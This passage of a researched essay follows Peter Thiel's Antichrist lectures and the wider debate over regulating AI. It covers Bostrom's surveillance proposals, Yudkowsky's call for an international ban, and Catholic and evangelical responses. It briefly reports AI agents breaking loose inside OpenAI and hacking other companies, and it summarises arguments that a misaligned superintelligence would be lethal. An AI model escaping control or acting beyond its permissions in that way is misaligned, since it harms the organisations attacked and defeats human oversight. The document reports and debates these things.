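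At the end of the paper, Bostrom suggests modest practical measures: background checks for workers in some biology laboratories, better tracking of key materials, and a stronger biological weapons convention.

Thiel still has reason to be suspicious, and many readers with no interest in the Antichrist would also find parts of Bostrom's argument alarming. Bostrom warns that a black ball might give governments only hours or days to respond, so he considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it on standby. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and says even some net increase in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. He adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone else would do as well as a new institution.

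In the 2024 Hoover Institution interview, Peter Robinson misquoted Bostrom's paper as prescribing effective global governance for "challenges such as nukes, pandemic dangers, techno threats". Bostrom wrote that "effective global governance" was needed to "reliably solve problems that involve challenges of international coordination". Robinson left out "reliably" and added the examples, probably to help his listeners. More importantly, he left out the context, so viewers heard an unconditional demand. Bostrom had just explained that perfect policing within each country would not stop governments from threatening one another, and his whole discussion depends on his hypothesis being true.

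Thiel's paraphrases of Bostrom vary in accuracy. He told Robinson that Bostrom's solution would "force people to not have too diverse a set of views". The nearest passage in the paper is about changing people's motives, such as the wish to kill millions, and Bostrom largely dismisses that remedy. Thiel's remark about monitoring "every keystroke" has a better basis, because Bostrom says that authorities running the Panopticon could see everything people type. But Bostrom designed the Panopticon for weapons that anyone could make at home. He doubts that domestic surveillance would help in a race between states, and he thinks it could make things worse. A 2026 article in Persuasion calling for a moratorium pointed out that the most capable AI systems currently require warehouses full of specialised chips, and that nearly all the best chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer.

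### Yudkowsky's case for a worldwide halt

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months before training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the large computer clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as training methods improved. He might exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology, but he would drop the exemption if it complicated the ban. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war if that was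 necessary to prevent large training runs.

The last two proposals caused an uproar, and Yudkowsky added explanations over the next two days. He meant that a coalition should bomb the datacentre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, not that it should use nuclear weapons first. He wrote that all law rests on force and that an honest advocate should admit this, but that lawful force differs from what people ordinarily call violence. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that attacking a country that had not signed would be extraordinary. The nearest precedent he gave was Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

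The demand is extreme because Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to kill everyone. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), a statement he co-wrote, argues that AI will not stop at human ability. In the board game Go, for example, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. The statement also argues that a system far more capable than people would very probably pursue goals of some kind, that these would very probably be the wrong ones because developers do not know how to instil the right ones, and that the system would then be lethal. Yudkowsky argued in TIME that engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this failure to try again.

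Other experts who take the danger seriously are much less certain. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years. He has also said he thought the risk was above 50 per cent. A person who accepts Hinton's lower figure could reasonably want strict regulation but refuse to risk a nuclear war over a datacentre.

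Yudkowsky wants the halt to be international because he thinks one reckless developer anywhere could kill everyone. He wrote that many AI researchers privately agree the race is dangerous but keep working because others would carry on without them. If only one country banned the work, its government could use the same excuse to lift the ban.

He also rejects a compromise in which the world's governments ban private development and build advanced AI together under strict controls. "By far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die," MIRI (2025) wrote of such a project. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, address the idea in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the online supplement to their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an international team of alchemists could not turn lead into gold any more than one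 alchemist could. Their ban would therefore deny superintelligence to its enforcers too, unlike the regimes in Thiel's favourite stories, whose rulers keep the best technology for themselves.

The supplement also answers two practical objections. The first is that nobody can stop a technology. *Can a technology really be stopped?* gives the counterexample of uranium enrichment, which private companies may not carry out without government oversight. The second, harder objection is that some countries would refuse to join. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that leaders who understood the danger would sign out of fear for their own lives, and that a coalition of major powers could deter the rest, by force if necessary. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025.

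That strike is a poor guide to what would happen if China or the United States broke the agreement. The authors' main answer depends on what leaders believe about the danger. They accept that a reckless government might go ahead if it thought AI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing it wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. But they think the evidence points to near-certain death, and that leaders will see this once they study the question. Whether or not they are right about the evidence, persuading several rival governments would be very hard.

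Yudkowsky's aims have not softened since. He told the *New York Times* that he would count the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty (quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*). A year after the book came out, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) pointed to AI agents that had broken loose inside OpenAI that May and were hacking other companies by July. A week later, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such a ban. Many other safety advocates would settle for far less, such as compulsory testing.

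### How Thiel reverses their position

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both think that people who understand a danger will accept limits they would otherwise refuse. Thiel agrees, and that frightens him. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a ban would pass only if policymakers realised their own children would die without one. In Thiel's account, the Antichrist would talk this way. Bostrom gives some support to this suspicion when he predicts that, after "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably back locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. An honest warning meant to save lives could still help a tyrant.

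Bostrom thinks weak global governance leaves the world exposed to catastrophe, while Thiel thinks that weakness offers the only way out of a tyranny. Thiel also doubts that stronger governance would prevent catastrophe. He told Robinson that a world state might be a "fantastic communist government" and its AI could still go mad and bring on Armageddon. This closely resembles MIRI's warning about a single international project. Neither side trusts a world authority to build superintelligence safely, but they disagree about whether governments could jointly forbid it without becoming such an authority.

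In the third reversal, altruism becomes a disguise. Thiel said at the Hoover Institution that the Antichrist "probably presents as a great humanitarian", a philanthropist and "an effective altruist". He thinks people should act like the Good Samaritan, who helps a stranger in one of Jesus's parables, but that a state which forced everyone to do so in a borderless world would produce something close to the opposite. This is a reasonable point about coercion, but it applies to any government that taxes people to help strangers, and most of those governments are not tyrannies.

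Together, the reversals leave an accused person with no defence. Somebody who sincerely believed that AI would kill everyone would warn the public, ask for safeguards and give money to the cause, but so would an impostor. To tell them apart, an observer would have to ask whether the danger is real and who would gain what powers from the proposed safeguard. Thiel says a great deal about those powers and much less about the danger. He told Ross Douthat in 2025 that AI was probably about as big a development as the internet in the late 1990s, and he doubts that a shortage of intelligence is holding back progress. His political disagreement with Yudkowsky therefore starts with their different forecasts about AI. Yudkowsky's ban would require huge sacrifices to prevent something that was never going to happen if Thiel is right, but even a serious risk of tyranny might be worth running if Yudkowsky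 is.

### Thiel's money, and his break with the movement

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000; it became MIRI in 2013. At first he wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible, but within a few years he had decided that making it safe had to come first. Thiel, a donor since 2005, offered $100,000 in February 2006 to match other people's donations and also joined the institute's board of advisers. The next year he put up half of a $400,000 matching fund. MIRI later listed his foundation among its largest donors, with about $1.6 million in total donations, a large sum for an organisation with a handful of staff.

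The connection also helped start the AI race, which Yudkowsky now wants to end by shutting down large training runs. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Thiel through the institute's annual conference in 2010, and his venture capital firm became an early investor in their new company, DeepMind, which Google later bought. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it named Thiel as one of its backers, and its founders said they wanted AI to benefit everyone.

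Thiel explained his disillusionment in a talk at Stanford in November 2022. He recalled that the institute's members had once meant to build a friendly AI, but around 2015 he noticed that they had become pessimistic and no longer seemed to be working very hard on it. He said they had gone from transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, to Luddites in about fifteen years, and he compared the group to a camp at Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert. Yudkowsky's post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" settled the matter for him. It was published on April Fools' Day that year, but the despair in it was real. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would probably not solve the alignment problem and should at least die trying.

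Thiel is right that the institute changed direction. He backed people who planned to build AI safely, and they came to believe that nobody knew how. Thiel thinks they lost their nerve. Yudkowsky would say they learned something about the problem, and researchers should be free to report unwelcome conclusions to a donor.

Thiel later claimed in Nashville that effective altruism has "brainwashed" many AI workers, implying that they no longer think for themselves. Even if this is true, effective altruism has had a limited effect on what they do, since their employers are still building more powerful systems.

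### The replies

Yudkowsky answered the San Francisco lectures in a short statement to the *Washington Post*, which Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025) reprinted. He said that, as he understood it, authorities in several Christian denominations did not consider "identifying the Antichrist with proposals to regulate the AI industry" compatible with conventional Christian belief. He made no argument of his own about theology or world government. His fullest answer on world government is still the explanation he added to the TIME article in 2023, where he described a coalition of countries enforcing one prohibition and admitted that it would use force against countries that had never agreed to it.

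Effective altruists have discussed the charge on their online forum, with more curiosity than outrage. One commenter, who follows Thiel's interviews closely, complained that he attacks the movement's mood and politics without addressing any specific technical claim, but thought some of his broader criticisms had merit. Another objected that effective altruists had not ignored the danger of permanent totalitarianism, and cited their long-standing concern about China.

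Some people in AI safety share part of Thiel's worry for secular reasons. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, argued in a 2025 essay that her colleagues too often turn to central control to make AI safe, and that they should look for approaches that leave room for experiment and competition. Both Thiel and many of the people he calls legionnaires could accept much of that.

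## The Catholic case for regulating AI, and Thiel's dispute with Rome

Pope Leo XIV wants governments to regulate AI. In May 2025, two days after his election, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, who responded to the first great industrial revolution with *Rerum Novarum* (1891). That document was an encyclical, a letter of papal teaching to the whole Church, on the condition of workers. Leo XIV said that AI posed fresh challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, followed a year later and called for regulation, which has made him one of Thiel's main targets. In Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic?*, the Vatican journalist Sandro Magister also connects the encyclical with the question of whether a culture in which people want technology to overcome human limits is compatible with the Christian view of human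 beings.

Leo inherited much of this position. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, Pope Francis urged countries to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. A year later two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI. They objected that a few powerful companies control the main AI applications, and in a passage on autonomous weapons they took seriously some researchers' warnings about a risk to humanity's survival. In July 2025 a message sent on Leo's behalf to a United Nations conference in Geneva asked for "coordinated local and global governance of AI".

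AI safety advocates would welcome most of this, but the Church has different reasons for it. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI development because he expects it to cause human extinction. *Antiqua et Nova* deals mainly with how AI affects work, schools, medicine, war and public debate while people still control it. A Catholic could support a treaty on those grounds and still think superintelligence is impossible. The Vatican also fears private power as much as public power, whereas Thiel warns mainly about governments.

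### Subsidiarity and world authority

Thiel thinks global regulation leads to a one-world state. Catholics rely on the principle of subsidiarity to prevent this. Pius XI stated it in paragraph 79 of *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), calling it a grave injustice for a larger body to take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. He had reason to care, since Mussolini's government was then trying to break up the Church's youth groups in Italy.

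Subsidiarity leaves to a family, school or town whatever it can manage, but it also gives higher levels the tasks that lower ones cannot perform. Applied to AI, this would let a school decide whether its pupils may use a chatbot and a national regulator decide which medical systems are safe. An international body would deal only with dangers that no country could control alone.

John XXIII applied the principle to the whole world in *Pacem in Terris* (April 1963), six months after the Cuban missile crisis. He wrote in paragraph 137 that worldwide problems need a public authority that can act worldwide, but that nations must set it up by consent and it must not take over the work of individual states. Benedict XVI was blunter in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009). Paragraph 67 calls for a "true world political authority" over disarmament, the economy, food, migration and the environment, and Benedict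 wanted it to have the power to enforce its decisions. In paragraph 57 he had warned against "a dangerous universal power of a tyrannical nature" and prescribed subsidiarity, with authority divided among several levels, as the safeguard. Francis wrote in paragraph 35 of *Laudate Deum* (2023) that a world authority need not be one person.

Thiel doubts that authority would stay divided among several levels, and thinks control of AI or nuclear weapons would end up at the top anyway. He has found a real weakness. Under subsidiarity, higher authorities take on the tasks that local bodies cannot handle, and a weapon that threatens everyone is the clearest case. The principle therefore protects a parish school from central control much better than it protects an AI laboratory. Benedict asked for law and for several levels of authority, but he did not explain who would stop the world authority if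 it broke the law.

The history of nuclear weapons supports Thiel only in part. Control was centralized within the United States, where only the president can order a launch. But no single authority controls nuclear weapons worldwide. Nine governments have them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has no army or weapons. A Catholic who wants the same arrangement for AI is asking for something that already exists for nuclear weapons, though it has not stopped every country determined to build a bomb.

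### The lectures in Rome

Thiel took his lectures to Rome in March 2026. The Vincenzo Gioberti Cultural Association and the Cluny Institute organised them jointly, according to an announcement that the Associated Press saw and PBS reported. The Italian association wants to renew the country's political culture, with "the restoration of Catholicism as the cornerstone of national identity" (CP24, 2026). Its namesake, a nineteenth-century priest and philosopher, proposed uniting Italy as a confederation headed by the pope.

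Early reports placed the lectures at the Pontifical University of St Thomas Aquinas, known as the Angelicum, where the future Pope Leo wrote his doctoral thesis in canon law. The university denied that it was organising the event, would host it or counted it among its initiatives. The Catholic University of America in Washington, where the Cluny Institute is based, also said it was not sponsoring or hosting Thiel in Rome. According to the National Catholic Reporter, Catholic University described the Cluny project as an independent initiative "incubated at the university". It had welcomed Thiel to its campus in 2023 to speak about René Girard.

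Thiel spoke at a private venue near the Vatican instead. The organisers admitted only invited guests, kept the list secret and banned phones and recording devices, according to nss magazine. Most guests were men in their twenties and thirties, and at least one was a priest. Some wore badges that read "The Biblical Antichrist".

Much of what the public knows about the content of the lectures comes from a critic, Antonio Spadaro, an Italian Jesuit and the under-secretary of the Vatican's department for culture and education. He discussed them at length with Gressani (2026) in *Pourquoi l’Église de Léon XIV dit non*, an interview for the French journal *Le Grand Continent*. One slide reproduced in the interview is dated 15 March, a day before the series is usually said to have started.

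Spadaro says Thiel sorted Christian history into two columns. The first, under the restrainer, was a "pagan Christianity" of the emperor Constantine, the old Latin Mass, sacred violence, inherited wealth and national conservatism. The second, under the end of history, was a "hyper-Christianity" of Mother Teresa, liberation theology, non-violence and a Church that gives up economic power. Spadaro thought the scheme was easy to present but bad history, because most of Christian life has been a mixture of the two.

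Thiel put the chance of a third world war at well under 20 per cent, the chance of a just peace at perhaps 20 per cent, and the chance of an "unjust peace", in which people give up freedom for quiet, at 60 per cent. He expected the Antichrist to work "political miracles" rather than supernatural ones, meaning promises to reconcile the irreconcilable without anyone having to give anything up, as in the book that makes Solovyov's emperor famous.

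These numbers show how worried Thiel is and about what. He explained no calculation behind them, and they depend mostly on the distinction between a just and an unjust peace. A treaty limiting AI could be classed as either.

### "American heresy"

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised both Francis and Leo on AI, published an essay in *Le Grand Continent* just before the lectures began. Its English title, "American Heresy: Should Peter Thiel Be Burned at the Stake?", echoes Simone de Beauvoir's essay "Must We Burn Sade?" and is not a literal call for execution. Patheos' *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision* (2026), a sympathetic summary by a conservative Christian blogger, still expresses some alarm at the phrase.

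The heresy in the title is political, as Benanti described Thiel's whole career as "a prolonged act of heresy against the liberal consensus", a line quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome*. Benanti's argument begins with Girard, who taught that people want things because other people want them, and that shared desires turn people into rivals and eventually lead to violence. Benanti says Thiel made this theory into a business doctrine. If competition is a form of collective madness, a sensible founder avoids it by building a monopoly. Facebook, which Thiel backed early, then made money from imitation.

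Benanti's political argument draws on *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, whose later edition has a preface by Thiel. Davidson and Rees-Mogg predict that digital technology will dissolve the nation state, companies will sell security and other public services, and a mobile elite will escape every jurisdiction. Benanti thinks control of computing has already become a new kind of sovereignty. He concludes that a government buying Palantir's software also accepts Thiel's view that society cannot govern itself.

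This serious charge about private power explains why a papal adviser on AI would care about Thiel, but it barely answers the Antichrist argument, which, as Patheos notes, Benanti says little about. He had reviewed Thiel's first *First Things* essay in an earlier article, but he may have misread it. According to Diakonos, Benanti took Thiel to believe that salvation can come only from "a despotic world government", which is what Thiel fears most. Benanti could fairly argue that Palantir's products would help to build such a government, but that is a claim about the effects of Thiel's business rather than about his beliefs.

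### Spadaro's objection

Spadaro argues that once Thiel has made "peace and safety" the slogan of the Antichrist, anyone who calls for de-escalation, regulation or international cooperation becomes suspect. Thiel's framing leaves them looking like dupes or accomplices, and makes refusing to speak of peace a sign of clear-sightedness. Spadaro compares this to the question "Have you stopped beating your wife?", which incriminates a man whether he answers yes or no. He reads Paul's warning as aimed at complacent people who think they no longer need saving, not as an attack on peace.

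Spadaro exaggerates slightly. Thiel gave a just peace a one-in-five chance, so he does not regard every peace as the Antichrist's. But Thiel has no test for telling a just peace from the Antichrist's, which is Spadaro's main complaint.

Spadaro is also more generous than most of Thiel's critics. He accepts that peace can be a cover for injustice and cites the 1945 Yalta conference, which he says stabilised Europe by leaving half the continent in subjection. He credits Thiel with taking biblical prophecy seriously and with refusing to reduce Christianity to good citizenship. He does not accuse Thiel of conscious bad faith, although he points out that new rules would restrict Palantir's business. Spadaro defines heresy as enlarging one fragment of Christian truth until it conflicts with the rest. He says Thiel leaves out Christ, prayer, the poor and the neighbour. Thiel had warned his audience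 at the start that he would not talk much about Christ.

Neither priest was delivering a judgment of the Church, which has no authority over Thiel, a Protestant. Some Catholics also thought his reception had been too hostile. Appia Institute's commentary *Peter Thiel & Co.’s Need for Theology* (May 2026) called the criticism "theologically relevant yet existentially misguided and ill-timed". It complained that Italian theologians had been snobbish to a powerful man with an evident need for theology.

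### "The Pope and the Antichrist"

Thiel answered in July with "The Pope and the Antichrist", written with Sam Wolfe for First Things. He opens with the photographers outside his supposedly secret venue and the priest who wondered aloud about burning him. He says the experience made him more sympathetic to Benedict XVI. The rest of the essay is an argument about what Benedict, born Joseph Ratzinger, privately believed.

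Thiel and Wolfe argue that Benedict thought he was living in the end times and hinted at it for sixty years before saying so. They start with his 1957 study of Bonaventure, a thirteenth-century theologian who refused to predict the date of the end but kept thinking about it. Benedict opened a 1988 lecture in New York with Solovyov's Antichrist, who holds a theology doctorate from the University of Tübingen. As pope, he had a cardinal lecture the Vatican's leadership on the same story in 2007 and quoted Immanuel Kant on the Antichrist in an encyclical that year. In 2015, two years after he resigned, he wrote to a Slovak politician that the Antichrist's power was expanding. In 2018 he told his biographer, Peter Seewald, that modern society was formulating an "anti-Christian creed" and punishing people who resisted it.

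Thiel and Wolfe then ask whom Benedict suspected. They consider his successor, Francis, and call the theory tempting, but reject it. Their answer is Hans Küng, a Swiss priest and theologian who taught alongside Ratzinger at Tübingen in the 1960s and later lost his licence to teach Catholic theology. Küng devoted much of his later career to a "global ethic" that all religions could share, on the principle that there can be no peace among nations without peace among religions. In 1996 Robert Spaemann, a philosopher and friend of Benedict's, attacked the project for offering a reasonable middle path between every pair of opposites. Thiel and Wolfe compare Spaemann's description with Solovyov's account of the emperor's bestselling book, which also pleases everyone, and the resemblance is striking. They regret that Benedict hinted instead of speaking plainly.

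AI appears once in Thiel and Wolfe's essay, in a list of dangers that young people fear, along with climate change, demographic collapse and nuclear weapons. Thiel and Wolfe make no argument about regulating it. Press reports gave a different impression. Fortune (2026) presented the essay as Thiel's fullest public case that the Antichrist is best understood as a technocrat, alongside the contrast with Dr. Strangelove that he had drawn in San Francisco. The National Catholic Reporter wrote that Thiel had insinuated that Francis was an Antichrist figure. The word "tempting" in the essay supports that reading, but the report omits that Thiel and Wolfe reject the theory. Thiel makes his case against AI rules in his lectures and interviews. The essay gives him the respected Catholic authority he needs to talk about the Antichrist at all.

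Thiel's essay is half convincing as a portrait of Benedict. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts that Benedict's writings easily show his lasting interest in the end of history. But the theologian Douglas Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, calls Thiel's opening claim that nobody else is discussing the Antichrist both odd and untrue. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) states that "Thiel misunderstands Ratzinger" and treats the essay as an attempt to enlist the late pope in support of a Catholicism allied with the Trump administration.

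The evidence that Benedict suspected Küng of being the Antichrist is weak. It consists of a repeated joke about Tübingen, a recommendation of Spaemann's essay and a good deal of inference. Thiel and Wolfe also leave out a meeting in September 2005, after Benedict became pope, when he received Küng at his summer residence for several hours. The Vatican's statement afterwards praised Küng's work on shared moral values, the same work that supposedly marked him as the enemy. Benedict may have been courteous to a man he distrusted, but he is unlikely to have commended the main project of someone he suspected of being the Antichrist.

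Benedict's late remarks on the Antichrist also concerned moral pressure on believers rather than world government. When he spoke to Seewald about the Antichrist's spiritual power, his examples were same-sex marriage, abortion and the creation of human beings in laboratories.

Thiel's largest omission is *Caritas in Veritate*, in which Benedict XVI called for a world political authority with the power to enforce its decisions, and named tyranny as the danger to avoid in building it. Thiel presents Benedict as the great modern watchman for the Antichrist, yet Benedict evidently saw no contradiction between that concern and his proposal. As a Protestant, Thiel is free to say Benedict was wrong, but he cannot use him to show that a Christian who takes the Antichrist seriously must oppose global governance.

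### The pope and China

Thiel had attacked Leo more directly on 30 June, two weeks before the essay appeared, drawing laughter from the audience at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado. He said the pope was inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent", according to the National Catholic Reporter, which cited CNN. He reasoned that *Magnifica Humanitas* might persuade American policymakers but Chinese leaders would ignore it, so only one side in the AI race would slow down.

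Massimo Faggioli, a church historian at Villanova University, took the remark as more than a joke, telling the newspaper that he heard in it a wartime mentality that treats anyone who is not working with us as working for the enemy. In his own article, Faggioli discussed the remark alongside the Trump administration's growing use of anti-communist language. Daniel Rober, who chairs Catholic studies at Sacred Heart University in Connecticut, thought Thiel wanted to provoke more than to engage. The commentator Francesco Sisci came to the same view that autumn, after Thiel had criticised Leo again in Nashville. Sisci (2026), in *Thiel vuole fare l'antipapa?*, calls Thiel a cultural provocateur who stirs up controversy because the publicity is useful to him.

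Many people share, for secular reasons, the worry behind Thiel's insult, which is that regulation would hand the lead to a less restrained rival. But that worry is a reason to bind both countries, as Francis's proposed treaty was meant to do, and Thiel also argues that people should fear anything that could bind both. If national rules help China and international rules help the Antichrist, Leo can recommend only that companies regulate themselves. Thiel may well be content with that, but he should then defend self-regulation on its merits.

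### Vance and the union of church and state

Thiel also quarrels with Rome because he does not want religious and political power in the same hands, an objection that has little to do with AI. In excerpts from the San Francisco lectures that the *Guardian* published, he said he worried that JD Vance, who became a Catholic in 2019, was too close to the pope. He hoped to see more fights between them, and called the danger a "Caesar-Papist fusion". According to Hale (2025), in *JD Vance’s Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist*, Thiel also said he had advised Vance to pray for Leo but not to take moral guidance from him. Christopher Hale, a partisan of Leo's, also claims that Thiel named the pope as a potential "manifestation" of the Antichrist, but a few lines later Hale reports a different accusation, that Leo is an "agent of the end times".

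The fear makes sense within Thiel's system. A world ruler who also spoke for God would command consciences as well as police forces, and Solovyov's emperor seeks that power when he summons the churches to his council. The fear also sets Thiel against Catholic integralists, who believe that the state should recognise the Catholic faith and help lead its citizens to salvation, with the Church superior in spiritual matters. Spadaro is an unexpected ally on this point. In 2017 he co-wrote a well-known attack on the convergence of Catholic integralism and evangelical fundamentalism in American politics, which he called an ecumenism of hate. Thiel's hosts in Rome, meanwhile, wanted to restore Catholicism to the centre of Italy's national identity.

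However, it fails as an objection to *Magnifica Humanitas*. Leo is asking elected governments to pass laws, as bishops, unions and companies do every day, and he cannot compel them. A Catholic vice president persuaded by Leo would not be merging church and state, just as one persuaded by Thiel would not be merging the state with Palantir. Appia Institute worries about a pope who serves an American president. That would harm both the Church and the country, but Leo's public differences with the administration make it look unlikely for now.

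Thiel has his own influence over Vance. According to the National Catholic Reporter, he once employed Vance at the investment firm Mithril Capital and gave $15 million to a group supporting his 2022 Senate campaign. In *Communion*, the 2026 memoir of his conversion, Vance calls Thiel "possibly the smartest person I'd ever met" and credits him with a large part in his return to Christianity. Rober told the newspaper that Thiel's influence on Catholic politicians should cause more concern than his ideas.

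## How evangelicals and the American religious right have received the argument

Thiel has quarrelled with the pope, but he might expect more support from American evangelicals, the Protestants who stress personal conversion and the authority of the Bible. Many of them already believe that a world dictator is coming. Lifeway Research, a Southern Baptist polling organisation, surveyed 1,000 Protestant pastors in January 2016, and about half said the Antichrist was a figure who would arise in the future. In April 2022 the Pew Research Center asked some 10,000 American adults whether they believed "we are living in the end times". Thirty-nine per cent of all respondents and 63 per cent of those in evangelical churches said yes.

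Some religious conservatives have welcomed Thiel's argument, but the two institutions that did most to promote it are a magazine with a Catholic editor and a nonprofit with close ties to his investment firm. Several evangelical writers have been suspicious of him, and some prominent religious conservatives want the government to restrain AI.

### His hosts and sympathisers

*First Things* has given Thiel his most respectable religious platform. Richard John Neuhaus, a Lutheran pastor who soon became a Catholic priest, founded the journal in 1990 to argue for religion in public life, and conservative Catholics, Protestants and Jews write for it. Its editor, R. R. Reno, published both of Thiel's essays with Sam Wolfe and discussed the first with Thiel on a podcast, First Things' *Where Is the Antichrist?* In 2015, before the lectures, the journal ran Thiel's "Against Edenism", in which he urged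 believers to hope for a transformed future rather than a return to Eden.

In *Return of the Strong Gods* (2019), Reno argues that Western leaders were so determined to prevent another Hitler that they spent decades after 1945 weakening people's loyalties to nation, faith and family. Thiel tells a similar story about how fear of the bomb affected science, which may help explain why Reno chose to publish him. But Reno wants to restore those loyalties, and he is not a libertarian. In January 2025 his magazine also published "A Future for the Family", a manifesto by Michael Toscano and four other conservatives who want public policy to make technology serve the household. By publishing both pieces, Reno has given space to a debate on the right about technology without committing the magazine to Thiel's side.

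The ACTS 17 Collective, which hosted the San Francisco lectures, is closer to Thiel. ACTS stands for "Acknowledging Christ in Technology and Society", according to Reason. The name also refers to Acts 17, the Bible chapter in which Paul preaches to the philosophers of Athens. Michelle Stephens founded the group to bring Christianity to wealthy and influential people, who she thinks need it as much as the poor do. Her husband, Trae Stephens, is a partner at Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm. The group has helped make Christianity a respectable subject in Silicon Valley, but its invitation to Thiel is weak evidence of what evangelicals elsewhere think of him.

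A more independent endorsement came from ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026), a website about religious freedom, in a commentary written around the time of the San Francisco lectures. Its writer called Thiel "a prophet in a tailored suit" and agreed with him that the words "peace and safety" can help a government centralise power, because the most dangerous kinds of control usually look like rescue. A reader could accept this without believing in an Antichrist. On the Catholic right, in *Why Is Peter Thiel so Preoccupied With the Antichrist?*, an article for the conservative magazine *Crisis*, Ventureyra (2026) also called Thiel a prophet, though an "end-time prophet" who had come "from the most unlikely quarter".

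### The Nashville lectures

In autumn 2026 Thiel took the argument to Nashville, a centre of American evangelicalism. The city is home to the headquarters of the Southern Baptist Convention, America's largest Protestant denomination, as well as the Bible publisher Thomas Nelson and much of the Christian music industry. According to the Pamphleteer's ticket page, *The Nashville Antichrist Lectures*, the local online daily hosted the series with an organisation called Meriwether Academy. A ticket for all four Mondays cost $100, and each evening had an hour's lecture and an hour of discussion. The organisers kept the address secret until shortly beforehand, declared the event off the record and banned devices.

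The venue was the Grand Lodge of Tennessee, the state headquarters of the Freemasons. Jill Smiley attended and described the scene in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (Smiley, 2026) for Baptist News Global, an independent outlet well to the left of the Southern Baptist leadership. A blood-red screen lit a dark Art Deco auditorium. Most of the audience were white men. The best-dressed sat in roped-off seats at the front, and most of the relatively few women sat upstairs. On the first night guards took away notebooks, pens, make-up, tins of nicotine pouches and Bibles, probably because they were looking for hidden recorders.

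The precautions failed. Less than an hour after the first lecture, which drew hundreds of people, the *Nashville Scene*, a local newspaper, had several complete recordings and transcripts, Motycka reported in *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures*. He called the evening "speculative theology that quickly turned into one man's theory of everything". The next lecture was also well attended, Motycka (2026) wrote in *Thiel Becomes Nashville's Edgiest Pastor*. *Politico* obtained recordings of both lectures.

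Thiel asked on those two evenings why so many public figures were suddenly talking about AI. He answered that AI is unpopular and they wanted to benefit from that. He said that Barack Obama "knows the Democrats have no ideas" but that the party could at least oppose AI. He said that Pope Leo "needed something politically popular to distract from the church's child sex abuse scandals". Tuddenham took both remarks from *Politico*'s recordings.

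The accusation against Leo does not fit the dates very well. Pope Francis asked for a binding AI treaty in January 2024, and Leo brought up AI two days after his election, before he had any need to change the subject. Nashville was also an awkward place to bring up abuse. In 2022 outside investigators reported that senior Southern Baptist officials had spent years ignoring and resisting people who said clergy had abused them.

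Thiel called the third lecture "Velocity of Antichrist". Jay PH, who covered it for VisuNews, says Thiel repeated his account of stagnation and presented Eliezer Yudkowsky as one of the people now holding science back. Thiel then held out a fistful of cash, asked the audience what it was, and said that money has only the value people believe it has. When somebody said they would like it anyway, he handed it over. His point was that people want the freedom to give and take money without permission, and that the Antichrist would abolish that freedom. Jay PH, who is hostile to Thiel, thought this closely resembled what evangelical preachers have long taught about the mark of the beast. He is right about the resemblance, and a Southern Baptist would probably have found this part of the series the most familiar.

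According to *Peter Thiel Warns That a Future Democratic President* (Uniting Now, 2026), an anonymous newsletter, Thiel said the Catholic Church would not stand firm against a hypothetical Democratic president, an Antichrist-like figure who would use technology regulation to impose a one-world government. He also reportedly called the United States the last form of the Roman Empire and said no other superpower would succeed it. The newsletter paraphrases these remarks rather than quoting them, so its account should carry less weight than the recordings. The account is also hard to reconcile with the view of Motycka, who heard the whole series and concluded that Thiel "never actually delivered his goods". Jay PH likewise thought he was hedging. Thiel may well have offered the president only as a possibility.

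Even the possibility would change his argument. In San Francisco he worried about world government and international finance. An American president who regulates AI would be enforcing national law, and would still have to make China obey before becoming a world dictator. The idea also follows familiar party lines. In 2013, Public Policy Polling asked American voters whether Obama was the Antichrist, and 13 per cent said yes. Among those who had voted for his Republican opponent, Mitt Romney, 22 per cent did.

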